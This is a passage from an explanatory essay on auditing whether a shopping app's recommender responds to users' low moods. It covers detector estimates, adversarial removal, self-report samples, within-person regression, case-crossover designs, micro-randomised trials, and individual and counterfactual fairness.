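| The detector's errors are independent of the offers | 20 points |
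| Offers depend only on the behaviour that the detector reads | 2.5 points |
| None | Anywhere from −17.5 to 65 points |

The second row shows the weighted estimate, and the last shows the range from the method of Kallus and colleagues. That range is so wide that the app could even be showing fewer offers to people in a low mood. A far better detector, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, narrows the range to between −6 and 31 points, which still includes zero. No detector in the phone studies came close to that accuracy for a new user.

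### Removing a mood that nobody recorded

A company might prefer to remove the mood from its data instead of measuring the leak. Recommenders often compress everything they know about a user into a list of numbers, called a representation, and make their predictions from that. Adversarial removal trains the representation so that it stays useful for predicting clicks but useless for predicting the attribute. It uses three models. An encoder $E$ turns a user's behaviour $x$ into a representation, a predictor $P$ uses the representation to predict clicks $y$, and an adversary $D$ tries to recover the mood $M$ from it. Training looks for

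$$\min_{E,\,P}\;\max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{click}}\big(P(E(x)),\,y\big)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{mood}}\big(D(E(x)),\,M\big),$$

where each $L$ is a prediction error and $\lambda$ sets how much the removal matters compared with accurate click predictions. In each round, the adversary adjusts itself to reduce its error in predicting the mood. The encoder then changes the representation to increase that error while keeping the click predictions good. If the training works, even a well-trained adversary ends up guessing.

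The formula contains $M$, so training requires the true moods. Without them, the adversary has no error to reduce and the encoder can't be trained to hide mood. The finished system can make recommendations without labels, but testing whether the removal worked still requires them. In their survey of fairness with missing demographics, Wang and colleagues list an adversarial method, FairGNN, for data in which some people's labels are missing, and adversarial reweighting for data with no labels at all. But adversarial reweighting gives more weight to people for whom the model predicts badly, which may help a neglected group without hiding who belongs to it.

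If the app kept its old slider records, it could train an adversary on them. But those records come only from users who answered the slider, when the feed was different, and the link between behaviour and mood may have changed since. Unlike race, mood also fluctuates, and users' usual moods are much easier to recover than the fluctuations, so an adversary trained on raw ratings would mostly learn to identify gloomy people. The encoder could defeat it by hiding users' usual moods while leaving signs of a bad evening in the representation.

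Guessed labels are a weak substitute for true ones. An adversary trained on a detector's guesses forces the encoder to hide whatever the detector picks up, but leaves any other signs of mood in place. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove a limit on how unfair the results can be when a company enforces fairness using imperfect labels. Suppose a detector flags the right number of occasions as low-mood but misses 40% of the truly low ones, and the company makes offers equally often on flagged and unflagged occasions. People in a low mood could still get offers up to 40 percentage points more often than average. The limit is useful only when errors are rare, and the company needs labelled data or a good prior estimate to know how rare they are.

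Another approach is to estimate the attribute for each person and correct the prediction accordingly. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, report that the corrected predictions generally still depend on the true attribute. They also describe Divol and Gaucher's earlier finding that, among predictors that never receive the attribute and whose predictions are independent of it, the most accurate one implicitly infers the attribute from the other inputs to cancel its influence. The app would therefore have to estimate everybody's mood continually to keep moods out of its feed with the least loss of accuracy.

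### Asking a few people

The most direct solution is to ask a small random sample of users about their mood, with their consent, and to keep the answers away from the recommender. With one answer from each of 1,000 users and the offer rates of the first example, the measured gap would usually fall within 7 points of the true 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller gap, such as 12% compared with 10%, the company would need about 12,500 answers. Random errors in the answers would shrink the measured gap, as the detector's errors did, so a small measured gap doesn't prove that the true one is small.

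The timing of the question also matters, because the offers people see can affect whether they answer. Suppose the app asks about mood after showing the feed, and people who are low and have just seen a pressure offer answer half as often as everybody else. Offers would then appear in 17.6% of the low answers instead of 30%, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to less than 8. The app can avoid this by asking before it ranks anything. People in a low mood may still skip the question more often, but that won't distort the gap if they would have received the same offers as those who answer. The company should also compare offers in these sessions with offers in sessions without the question, because being asked may change what people do next.

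With a labelled sample, the company can also estimate how probable a low mood is for each combination of inputs to its model, because it knows every input. It then meets the condition under which the weighted estimator is unbiased, and can apply that estimator to millions of sessions in which it didn't ask users about their mood. The company will need to update these estimates, because a change to the feed can change both people's moods and how they behave in them. An outside auditor could not do this without access to the inputs.

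### Planting signs of a low mood

An outsider can run a different test that needs no labels. The consumer group creates pairs of simulated accounts with the same purchase history and randomly picks one of each pair to act like somebody in a low mood. That account might scroll slowly at two in the morning, linger on sad videos and search for "how to get over a breakup". Because the group assigned the behaviour at random, a consistent difference in offers must be a response to it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 18.6% and 12.2%, the group would need about 500 sessions of each kind. A company can run a similar test with less work by editing the inputs in copies of real records and feeding them to its model.

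Simulated accounts have no moods, so the test measures how the app responds to behaviour that the auditor associates with low moods. To estimate the effect on people, the auditor also needs to know how much more often people behave this way when they are low. Suppose the offers depend only on whether someone scrolls in a certain way, which raises the offer rate by 6.3 points, and people scroll this way on 60% of low occasions and 20% of others. The gap between moods is then $0.4 \times 6.3$, or about 2.5 points. The auditor can get these percentages only from self-reports.

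The test can also miss a leak. If the app reacts to what people type and the auditor plants only slow scrolling, both accounts get the same offers, even if the true gap is 20 points. New accounts also have no usual scrolling speed to compare with a bad evening's, so the auditor would have to run each account for weeks to let the app learn its normal behaviour before simulating a bad night. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the app responds to signs of a low mood, but a negative result covers only the signs the auditor thought of.

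### The privacy cost

If the company uses self-reports to check that mood plays no part in the feed, it has to start asking about moods again, which is what users complained about. The answers could leak, or the advertising department could take an interest in them. The model that estimates the probability of a low mood from a user's inputs is a greater risk because it is a working mood detector that the company would have built only for the audit.

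Lenders offer a partial precedent. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders may ask applicants to volunteer their race, on the understanding that the answer will not affect the decision and will be used only to check compliance. The app could ask users about their mood on similar terms. It could store the answers apart from users' accounts, or let an outside body collect them, and delete both the answers and the detector once it has the estimate.

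The auditor could also ask each person only once. For estimating the overall gap, 12,500 answers from different people are at least as informative as 125 answers from each of 100 people, and they reveal far less about any individual. A hundred ratings from one person would show fairly accurately whether she is generally unhappy, which she may not have told anyone. But with only one answer per person, the auditor can't distinguish people who are generally unhappy from people having a bad day. That requires asking the same people repeatedly, which reveals more about each of them.

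## Comparing a person's low days with the same person's other days

An auditor who repeatedly asks the same people about their mood can compare each user's low days with her other days. This test isn't available for race, which doesn't change from day to day. The user's address and taste in shoes also stay the same, so none of the three can explain why she gets more pressure offers when she is low.

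A bank's auditor cannot make this comparison for race, because an applicant's race is the same at every application. The auditor must instead compare the applicant with other people and then argue about whether they were alike in everything else that matters. A few attributes change. The holidaymaker in the example from Cimpean and colleagues makes some payments from home and some from another continent, so an auditor could compare how a fraud detector treats the two. But while a mood can fall and recover several times a month, a change of religion or legal gender usually happens once, if at all, and much else in a person's life may change with it.

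### Ana and Ben

Suppose the consumer group recruits two users, Ana and Ben. For 100 days, each records their mood before opening the app and then notes whether it shows a pressure offer.

| | Low days | Low days with an offer | Other days | Other days with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 12 (15%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Ben | 20 | 7 (35%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Both | 100 | 19 (19%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

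Ana and Ben each get offers 5 percentage points more often when they are low. In the combined figures, offers are 7 points less common on low days, so an auditor who had only the bottom row would conclude that the app holds back offers when people are low. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because Ben gets many more offers than Ana in any mood, perhaps because he shops more, and most of the "other" days are his.

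The combined gap is a weighted average of two comparisons. Within each person, a low day adds 5 points. Between the two people, Ana is low on 80% of days and gets offers on 14% of all her days, while Ben is low on 20% and gets them on 31%. That is a fall of 17 points for a rise of 0.6 in the share of low days, or about −28.3 points per unit. The combined gap is

$$0.64 \times 5 \;+\; 0.36 \times (-28.3) \;\approx\; -7.$$

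The weight of 0.36 is the share of the variance in low mood that lies between Ana and Ben. That share was 54% to 63% in the mood reports that Schneider and colleagues collected, so the comparison between people would have more than half the weight in data like theirs.

Combining people's data can also create a gap between low days and other days that no individual experiences. A different app might ignore daily moods and show offers to Ana on 30% of her days and to Ben on 10% of his. If Ana is low on 80% of days and Ben on 20%, over the same number of days, offers appear on 26% of low days and 14% of other days, although neither person gets more offers when low. Comparing each person's low days with their other days correctly finds no response to daily mood. But it would also find none if the app had picked Ana *because* she is usually low, since comparing Ana only with herself removes the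 effect of her usual mood along with that of her income and address. An auditor who suspects that the app targets generally gloomy people therefore still has to compare different people, with all the difficulties of an audit for race.

### Subtracting each person's average

Fixed-effects regression extends the comparison to any number of users. Let $Y_{it}$ be 1 if user $i$ gets a pressure offer on day $t$ and 0 if not, and let $L_{it}$ be 1 on her low days and 0 on others. The model is

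$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta L_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

The term $\alpha_i$ stands for everything stable about the user that affects her offers, whether or not anybody has measured it. Subtracting each user's averages removes it:

$$Y_{it} - \bar Y_i = \beta\,(L_{it} - \bar L_i) + (\varepsilon_{it} - \bar\varepsilon_i).$$

For Ana and Ben, this gives a $\beta$ of 5 points. If $L$ were race, $L_{it} - \bar L_i$ would be zero for every person on every day, so $\beta$ could not be estimated. *Causal inference on human behaviour* (Bailey, Jung and colleagues, 2024) lists methods that control for unobserved stable confounders among the partial solutions for observational data. They are partial because whatever changes from day to day stays in $\varepsilon_{it}$.

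The method compares each person with themselves, but it still needs data from many people. Ana would have to keep her diary for more than five years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in her own offers. A hundred users like her could pool their diaries and have the same chance in about three weeks.

The regression estimates an average response that gives the most weight to users whose mood varies most. A user who is low on a share $p$ of days has weight $p(1-p)$, so a user who is always or never low has no weight. Suppose half the users are low on 5% of days and get 20 points more offers on those days, while the other half are low on 50% of days and get no extra offers on them. The average response across users is 10 points, but the regression gives about 3. Errors in the mood reports shrink the estimate further, because subtracting each person's average removes much of the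 real variation in mood but little of the error.

### A year of screenshots

Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) separated the two comparisons in phone data. Their study, *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, followed 145 adults for a year. Software took a screenshot every five seconds while their phones were in use, which produced 111 million images. A computer vision model rated how negative or positive each image was on a scale from 1 to 9. Every two weeks, the participants filled in questionnaires about anxiety and depressive symptoms.

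About 57% of the variance in the daily average rating was within persons. (The abstract also describes anxiety and depression as varying mostly within persons, but the paper's own model of depressive symptoms suggests the opposite. People's baselines had a standard deviation of 11.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the variation the model left unexplained.)

Kelly and colleagues split each day's rating into the person's average for the year and that day's departure from it, just as a mood can be split into a usual level and a fluctuation. They used both parts to predict the person's next report of depressive symptoms, scored from 0 to 60. The coefficients are in points on that scale per standard deviation of the rating.

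| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day's departure from the person's average | −0.364 | 0.164 | 0.028 |
| The person's average | 0.779 | 2.283 | 0.733 |

People reported slightly more symptoms after the content on their screens was more negative than usual for them, but those who saw more negative content than other people did not report significantly more. Kelly and colleagues conclude that mental health is linked to short-term fluctuations in exposure but not to average exposure.

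The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The study has thousands of days to compare within persons but only 145 personal averages, so the standard error is 14 times as large for the between-person coefficient as for the within-person one. The 95% confidence interval for the between-person coefficient runs from about −3.7 to 5.3. The data are therefore consistent with no between-person effect and with one ten times as strong as the within-person effect.

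The within-person effect is also small, and it varies between people with an estimated standard deviation of 1.74. If it follows a bell curve, about four in ten participants had the opposite pattern, with more symptoms after more *positive* content. For anxiety, the corresponding coefficient was almost exactly zero. But on days when the content was calmer than usual, negative content was more strongly associated with both anxiety and depressive symptoms.

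The design is observational, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, and it measures the content of screens instead of moods. The symptom questionnaires ask about the previous week or two, so they cover some of the same days as the screenshots. A bad fortnight at work could have made someone feel depressed and also filled her screen with gloomy emails. Comparing her with herself at other times rules out her personality as the explanation, but not temporary circumstances like trouble at work.

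### Starting from the offers

The case-crossover design, which Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991, needs mood reports only for the days when something happened and a few comparison days, whereas a fixed-effects audit needs one for every day. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* (Shahn, Hernán and Robins, 2022) explains the design with a study of heart attacks. In a simplified version, researchers ask each patient whether they exercised in the hour before the attack and in the same hour the day before. They then divide the number of patients who exercised only before the attack by the number who exercised only on the previous day, leaving out those who did the same on both days. The original study estimated that vigorous exercise multiplied the immediate risk by 5.9.

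For the app, the event is a pressure offer and the exposure is a low mood. Suppose the auditor pairs each of Ana's and Ben's offer days with a randomly chosen day of the same person's. The expected ratio is

$$\frac{\text{pairs with low mood only on the offer day}}{\text{pairs with low mood only on the comparison day}} = \frac{8.0}{6.4} = 1.25.$$

This lies between Ana's ratio of 1.5 (15% to 10%) and Ben's of about 1.17 (35% to 30%). Dividing the combined rates instead gives 0.73 (19% to 26%), which is wrongly below 1 when both individual ratios are above 1.

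Researchers usually justify the design by five conditions, which Shahn and colleagues list and then make precise: the event starts abruptly, the exposure affects it only briefly, nothing that changes over time causes both, the exposure has no trend, and its effect is the same for everybody. They also identify a bias that occurs when the exposure has an effect and other strong causes of the event persist over time. They recommend the design for testing whether the exposure has any effect, but advise caution about its estimates of the effect's size.

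Their analysis also assumes that the event is rare. Heart attacks are rare, but Ben gets a pressure offer on nearly a third of his days. If the auditor takes comparison days only from days without an offer, the expected ratio rises from 1.25 to about 1.34. If offers were rare, this choice would make almost no difference.

The choice of comparison days also matters when moods have a trend. *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings* explains that if an exposure rises steadily, comparison days taken only from before the event will always have less of it. Suppose users' moods get worse between September and December. Low days are then less common before an offer than on the day of the offer, so offers seem to follow low moods even if the app ignores mood. *A novel weighting method to remove bias from within-subject exposure dependency* deals with a related bias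 that arises when a person's exposure depends on their earlier exposure, as mood depends on earlier mood.

One way to correct for trends is to take comparison times from both before and after the event. *Extreme temperature and humidity exposure elevates acute intracerebral hemorrhage risk* compares the weather when a stroke began with the weather at the same hour on the same weekday in the other weeks of that month. A stroke at 10:00 on Friday 8 October 2021 would be compared with 10:00 on 1, 15, 22 and 29 October. This works for weather because a stroke can't affect later weather. It is riskier for moods, since an offer, or the purchase it leads to, may affect how the user feels afterwards.

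### What else differs on a low day

Time of day is the clearest rival explanation for a within-person gap, and an auditor can control for it by comparing visits made at the same hour. Suppose a user opens the app 100 times at night and 100 times during the day, and is low on 60 of the night visits and 20 of the daytime ones. The app shows pressure offers on 30% of night visits and 10% of daytime visits, regardless of mood. She then gets offers on 25% of her low visits and about 17% of the others. The gap disappears if the auditor compares her low visits with her other visits separately for night and day.

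Matching by the hour isn't always appropriate, because time of day is one of the proxies for mood that remain after the app deletes its mood field. If the model shows more offers at night because people who are low at night buy more, matching hides part of the leak that the auditor is looking for. The unmatched figures of 25% and 17% correctly describe what happens to this user, while the matched figures show only whether the app responds to anything about her mood beyond the time.

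Sleep poses a similar problem. Bailey and colleagues use it as an example when discussing whether happiness improves health. Poor sleep may reduce both happiness and health, so researchers should adjust for it. But unhappiness may also cause poor sleep, which then damages health, and adjusting for sleep would remove part of the effect they want to measure. They conclude that sleep plausibly works in both ways at once. For the app's user, a short night may leave her low the next evening and too tired to type her own searches, so she scrolls through whatever the app suggests. A low mood may also keep her awake and scrolling at two in the morning. An auditor could adjust for last night's sleep, which came before tonight's mood, but not for tonight's sleep. That helps, but a low mood that began earlier may also have disturbed last night's sleep.

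Life events are harder to adjust for because the auditor rarely knows about them. Someone who loses her job feels low and starts looking for cheaper groceries, and the app answers her searches with discounts that expire at midnight. She gets more pressure offers on low days, but the app may be responding only to the searches. A diary of events would not fully solve this. Bailey and colleagues point out that people anticipate events, so their emotional reactions can come first. An employee who expects bad news on Friday may already feel low and be spending less on Wednesday.

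The effects of a mood may also carry over to later days. Suppose the app updates its user profiles overnight and so adds 5 points to the offer rate on the day after a low one. If the day-to-day autocorrelation of mood is 0.26, the figure for negative moods in the daily diaries of Schneider and colleagues, then comparing today's offers with today's mood shows a gap of only $5 \times 0.26$, or 1.3 points. The auditor would find the full 5 points by comparing today's offers with yesterday's mood. The right interval depends on how fast the effect appears and fades. Bailey and colleagues give the example of an alcoholic drink, which may raise someone's confidence for an evening but not for a week. An app that responds within minutes could likewise look harmless in an analysis of whole days.

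Carry-over causes another problem for fixed-effects regression. The method subtracts a user's average mood from today's mood, and that average includes her later moods, so the method assumes that today's offers don't affect those later moods. A recommender that changes the moods it responds to violates this assumption.

### Randomising what the app shows

The company could avoid many of these problems by letting chance decide what users see. In a micro-randomised trial, researchers randomise each participant at every "decision point" instead of once at the start. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) illustrates the design with HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. At each decision point, the app randomly sends an activity suggestion or sends nothing, and researchers count the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. Researchers can then test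 whether the suggestion's effect depends on something that changes over time, such as how long the person has been in the trial.

The changing variable could also be a recent mood. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if the shopping app randomly shows a pressure offer at session $t$, let $M_t$ be the mood a user reported beforehand, and let $Y_t$ be her spending in the next hour. A simple model is

$$\text{expected } Y_t \;=\; (b_0 + b_1 M_t)\,Z_t \;+\; a_1 M_t \;+\; a_0 X_t,$$

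where $X_t$ contains other things measured before the session. The coefficient $b_1$ is the change in the offer's effect for each extra point of mood. If it is negative, pressure offers raise spending more when people are low, and a model that maximises spending has something to gain from detecting low moods.

In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) used this model with 1,565 newly qualified doctors. Every week for six months, they randomly assigned each doctor to receive phone notifications about mood, activity or sleep, or none. The notifications contained either tips, such as "Treat yourself to your favorite meal", or summaries of the doctor's own data. The outcome was the doctor's average daily mood rating that week.

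The estimate of $b_1$ was −0.052, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.081 to −0.023. After a week with an average mood of 3, notifications raised the next week's average by an estimated 0.19 points. After a week with an average of 9, they lowered it by an estimated 0.12. A mood as low as 3 was rare, about three standard deviations below the mean. For the middle half of weeks, with moods between 6.5 and 8, the estimated effects ranged from almost zero to −0.07. NeCamp and colleagues still suggest sending notifications only when the previous week's mood was below 7, subject to further trials. A health app that withheld moods from its scheduler would lose the improvement from timing notifications by mood.

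Their analysis used the raw mood rating, so it can't show whether notifications help people who are generally low or people having an unusually bad week. Separating these requires one interaction between the treatment and each person's average mood, and another between the treatment and the person's departure from that average. *Positive effects of brief body exercises on mood* estimates both for short exercise sessions. When people's mood beforehand was worse than usual for them, the exercises increased their energy more but did less for how pleasant they felt. None of the three interactions with average mood was significant, but their standard errors were ten to seventeen times as large as those of the within-person interactions, so, as in the screenshot study, this is weak evidence that differences between people don't matter.

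The trial randomises the notification or offer, not the mood, so it can show that an offer works better on low days but not that low mood is the reason. Tiredness or the time of day may be responsible. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026) spent 60 days sending 373 adults randomly chosen messages based on psychotherapy techniques, and asked for a mood rating three hours after each one. None of the six kinds of message significantly improved mood on average. But two kinds helped people in poor or fair health when the messages arrived in the morning, and two others worked less well in the late afternoon. Researchers who found that effects differed by mood would need to check whether the time of day explained the difference.

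These trials estimate what researchers call a causal excursion effect:

$$E\big[\,Y_{t+1}(\text{past},1) - Y_{t+1}(\text{past},0) \;\big|\; S_t = s\,\big].$$

Here "past" is whatever sequence of treatments the person has received so far, 1 and 0 mean treating and not treating at time $t$, and $S_t$ is the changing variable of interest, such as mood. The effect is therefore specific to the trial's schedule. Someone who has seen a countdown timer in half of her sessions may react less to the next one than someone who has seen few.

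Users also affect the schedule if they decide when to open the app. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) randomises what psychotherapy students do after each practice session they start, so the number and timing of decision points differ between students. In a shopping app, frequent users would contribute most of the data, and if they open the app more when their mood is low, the average effect would mostly reflect low sessions.

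Randomisation also makes carry-over easier to test, because chance determined the earlier treatments too. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), a companion paper on data analysis, checks whether activity suggestions in HeartSteps worked differently if the person had received planning help the previous evening. The estimated difference was 0.046, with a confidence interval from −0.228 to 0.320. This result gives no evidence of carry-over, but the interval is too wide to rule it out.

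A trial that assigns offers at random can't measure the leak, because the app's model no longer chooses them. To measure it, the company could randomise the model instead. *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth* describes a similar trial, in which chance determined whether an algorithm or a random draw picked a young person's next exercise. The shopping app could switch at random between its current model and a version that doesn't use scrolling speed. If the gap between a user's low and other sessions is 5 points with the first model and 2 with the second, scrolling speed accounts for 3 points of the app's response. Time of day and life events can't explain the difference between the models, because chance spreads them evenly across both.

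### Treating the same person alike on two days

A within-person gap shows that the app treats somebody differently on different days. To call that unfair, an auditor needs a rule about which days should be treated alike. The nearest existing rule is individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 and which requires similar treatment for similar individuals. For person-moments, it could say that the treatments $x_{it}$ and $x_{is}$ of person $i$ at times $t$ and $s$ must satisfy

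$$|x_{it} - x_{is}| \;\le\; K\, d\big((i,t),(i,s)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two moments and $K$ sets how strict the rule is. If two moments are at distance zero, the treatment must be identical.

What individual fairness requires then depends on which differences between days count towards the distance. A user who searches for a winter coat on Tuesday should see coats on Tuesday, so searches count. If mood doesn't count, two evenings that differ only in her mood are at distance zero and must get the same feed. If mood does count, the app may respond to it. Unawareness limits the inputs, whereas individual fairness limits how much the treatment can vary.

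Proxies are also a problem when choosing the distance. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, note that an algorithm can satisfy individual fairness and still treat protected groups differently if the distance includes proxies such as postcode or favourite music genre. If the company leaves mood out of the distance but includes scrolling speed, an evening of slow scrolling counts as different from the person's other evenings, and the app can treat it differently. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to be public. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, but no such body has said how alike a person's good and bad evenings are.

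Gupta and Kamble extend individual fairness to decisions made over time. They consider treatments that everybody would rank in the same way, such as larger loans or lower prices, and define two rules. *Fairness-across-time* requires similar cases to get similar treatment whenever they arrive. *Fairness-in-hindsight* is one-sided and requires only that nobody gets noticeably worse treatment than similar cases got in the past:

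$$x_t \;\ge\; x_{t'} - K\, d(c_t, c_{t'}) \quad \text{for every earlier } t',$$

where $c_t$ describes the case at time $t$. Suppose a bank lends a small amount to one applicant and much more to a similar applicant a year later. This breaks fairness-across-time, but not fairness-in-hindsight, because the first applicant got as much as anyone like her had received by then.

Gupta and Kamble prefer the one-sided rule because it lets a company act on what it learns. Their example is a bank in a new market that doesn't know whether younger or older applicants default more often. Under fairness-across-time, the bank must lend every later 18-year-old the same amount it lent the first, so an early mistake costs it something each time. Under fairness-in-hindsight, it can start with small loans for everybody and raise them once it knows who repays. Gupta and Kamble prove that, in a broad range of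 settings, the average loss per decision from this strategy shrinks towards zero. The same strategy would have an odd result in the shopping app. The company would start by sending everyone frequent pressure offers and then reduce them, because the rule forbids it to increase them.

Fairness-in-hindsight also fits passing states badly. Suppose the app hides gambling advertisements from a user on a bad night, and the distance ignores mood. Her next good night then counts as the same case, and the rule allows later treatment to be kinder but not harsher, so the app must hide the advertisements that night and on every later night like it. A company that expected this might not make the exception at all. If the distance includes mood, the exception can end when the mood does, but the app can also show *more* gambling advertisements on bad nights than on good ones.

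*Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) cites a rule that keeps the price for each group of customers close to what that group was offered in the last few periods. Applied to one person, a rule like this would need no record of her mood. If her chance of a pressure offer may not differ by more than 5 points between any two days in a month, then the gap between her low days and her other days that month can't exceed 5 points, whichever days were low. The company could check this from its own logs. But the limit would also apply to changes unrelated to mood, such as a seasonal sale, and it would do nothing about the difference between Ana and Ben. Still, people do seem to compare prices with past ones. Gupta and Kamble cite research which found that customers use past prices as reference points and consider an increase unfair if it exceeds what they think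 costs justify.

Cimpean and colleagues record when each person belongs to a group, so they can calculate fairness between groups over any chosen period. Their measure is the negative absolute difference between two groups' rates of favourable treatment, so zero is perfect. If the groups are low days and other days, Ana and Ben's combined records score −0.07, while each person's records score −0.05 separately. The absolute value hides the fact that the combined gap and the personal gaps have opposite signs, so for moods it would be better to calculate a signed difference for each person and average them.

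The stretch of history must also be long enough to include both kinds of day. Ana is low on 80% of days, so even if her days were independent, about one week in five would contain only low days. Because moods persist, the real share would probably be higher.

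## Whether "had the mood been different" has a clear meaning

Comparing Ana's low days with her other days shows how the app usually treats her when she is low, but not what she would have seen last Tuesday evening had she been in a better mood. A claim about what would have happened in different circumstances is a counterfactual. Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction about someone would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. Critics argue that "had it been different" has no clear meaning for race and sex. If it has none for moods either, nobody can say whether the app meets the requirement.

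### Changing somebody's race and nothing else

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) describe a general method for evaluating counterfactuals: decide what stays fixed, change the thing in question, and work out what follows. The method is easy to apply to the question of whether a window would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown a rock at it. It is much harder to apply to the claim that a university would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina. Changing only her skin colour would hardly amount to changing her race, but if we also changed her surname, first language, grandparents and schooling, the applicant would barely be the same person.

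Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the main theories of race do little to clarify what it would mean for someone's race to have been different. Sceptics think that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Social constructivists think that history and political power created racial categories, which makes it hard to vary somebody's race separately from those social relations. Race would be easy to swap if it were a biological trait, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider that theory scientifically outdated.

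*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) traces the difficulty to modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism, which somebody could change without affecting the others. Its main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. To isolate the first arrow, a researcher imagines that everybody applies to the mathematics department, then compares those who report being male with those who report being female.

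Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means as a social category. In a world without that association, "male" and "female" would mean something else. They compare separating sex from such associations to asking what effect being Catholic has apart from the Mass, the Pope and belief in the resurrection. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but the Mass is still part of Catholicism rather than an effect of it. They also argue that without such social meanings, sex would be like having attached earlobes. A university that rejected people for their earlobes would be irrational or unkind, but there wouldn't be the special moral reasons to object that there are to sex discrimination.

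An older objection from statistics is Donald Rubin and Paul Holland's slogan "No causation without manipulation", which restricts causes to things an experimenter could in principle assign. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, explains that Holland distinguishes treatments, such as drugs, from attributes, such as race, which nobody can change without changing other characteristics. Dong finds the rule too strict, because scientists routinely and successfully study attributes as causes, but still advises against using race as a cause by default, since people disagree about what it is. If race depends on ancestry by definition, changing a girl's race also changes her ancestors' race. If it doesn't, her ancestors' race stays the same, and the consequences for her could be quite different.

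A common reply is that researchers can change what a decision-maker believes about a person's race without changing the person's race. In résumé experiments, they send employers applications that are identical except for a name that suggests one race or another, and count the invitations to interview. Kusner and colleagues also argue that experimenters can vary the perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart disagree, because they think researchers must settle what race is before they can say what a perception of it is.

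That seems too demanding. If applications identical except for the name get different numbers of invitations, employers are responding to the names, whatever race turns out to be. But the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to a particular applicant if she had been of another race, because her race may have affected which schools and jobs are on her résumé. The consumer group's simulated accounts likewise can't show what Ana would have seen in a different mood.

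### The same person in another mood

Most of the objection to imagining somebody's race changed doesn't apply to imagining their mood changed for an evening. If Ana had been cheerful on Tuesday, she would have had the same grandparents, schooling and address. We know she would still have been Ana, because she has been cheerful on other days. Unlike race, her low mood on Tuesday isn't a social category with a history.

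This defence works less well for a person's usual level of mood. Ana is low on 80% of days. If she were usually cheerful, she might also have a different job, different friends and better health, so it is as unclear for her as for Nora what else would have to change.

Experimenters can also change moods deliberately, with films, music or memories. *The Manipulation of Affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found an average effect of 1.32 standard deviations. On a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from an average mood to one lower than about 91% of people's, or higher than about 91% if the aim was to cheer them up. Participants reacted more strongly to negative material than to positive.

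Films are particularly effective at inducing moods. Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019), in *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, combined 45 studies with 6,675 participants and found that negative films changed how pleasant people felt by 1.49 standard deviations and positive films by 1.22. A researcher could therefore toss a coin to decide whether Ana watches a sad film or a neutral one before she opens the app, but nobody could assign her race in a similar way.

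But it is doubtful that the coin toss assigns Ana a mood. Dong discusses the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi's argument that scientists could in principle assign race to embryos by altering their genes and swapping the embryos between mothers. Dong answers that the scientists would be assigning genetic engineering and an upbringing, not race itself. By the same reasoning, the researcher assigns Ana a film rather than a mood.

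### What a sad film changes

An ideal intervention on a mood would change only the mood and whatever the mood then affects. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that interventions on mental states are rarely like this. They are usually "fat-handed", meaning they change several things at once. They are also "soft", meaning they push a mental state in some direction without fixing its value. For example, after the same sad film, Ana might rate her mood at 30 and Ben his at 55.

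Experiments with films support the first point. *The influence of an induced negative emotional state on autobiographical memory coherence* reports that a sad film raised sadness by 1.44 standard deviations and lowered happiness by 1.46. These may be a single change, since Joseph and colleagues found that inducing negative emotions generally reduces positive ones, which suggests that the two are opposite ends of one scale. But ratings of other emotions changed too. The type of film (sad, happy or neutral) explained 49% of the variance in how sadness changed, after accounting for stable differences between people, and an average of 17% for the emotions other than sadness and happiness. Even the neutral film made people slightly less sad.

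Films also affect arousal, how alert or activated a person feels. In the combined studies, Fernández-Aguilar and colleagues found that negative films changed arousal by 1.77 standard deviations, more than they changed pleasantness. Recollection also has side effects. *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* describes an experiment in which recalling a happy event reduced anger about as much as it increased happiness.

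A simple calculation shows how side effects can mislead. Let $b$ be the change in a user's impulse spending for each extra point of mood, and $c$ the change for each extra point of agitation. A film that changes mood by $\Delta M$ and agitation by $\Delta F$ then changes spending by

$$\Delta Y = b\,\Delta M + c\,\Delta F.$$

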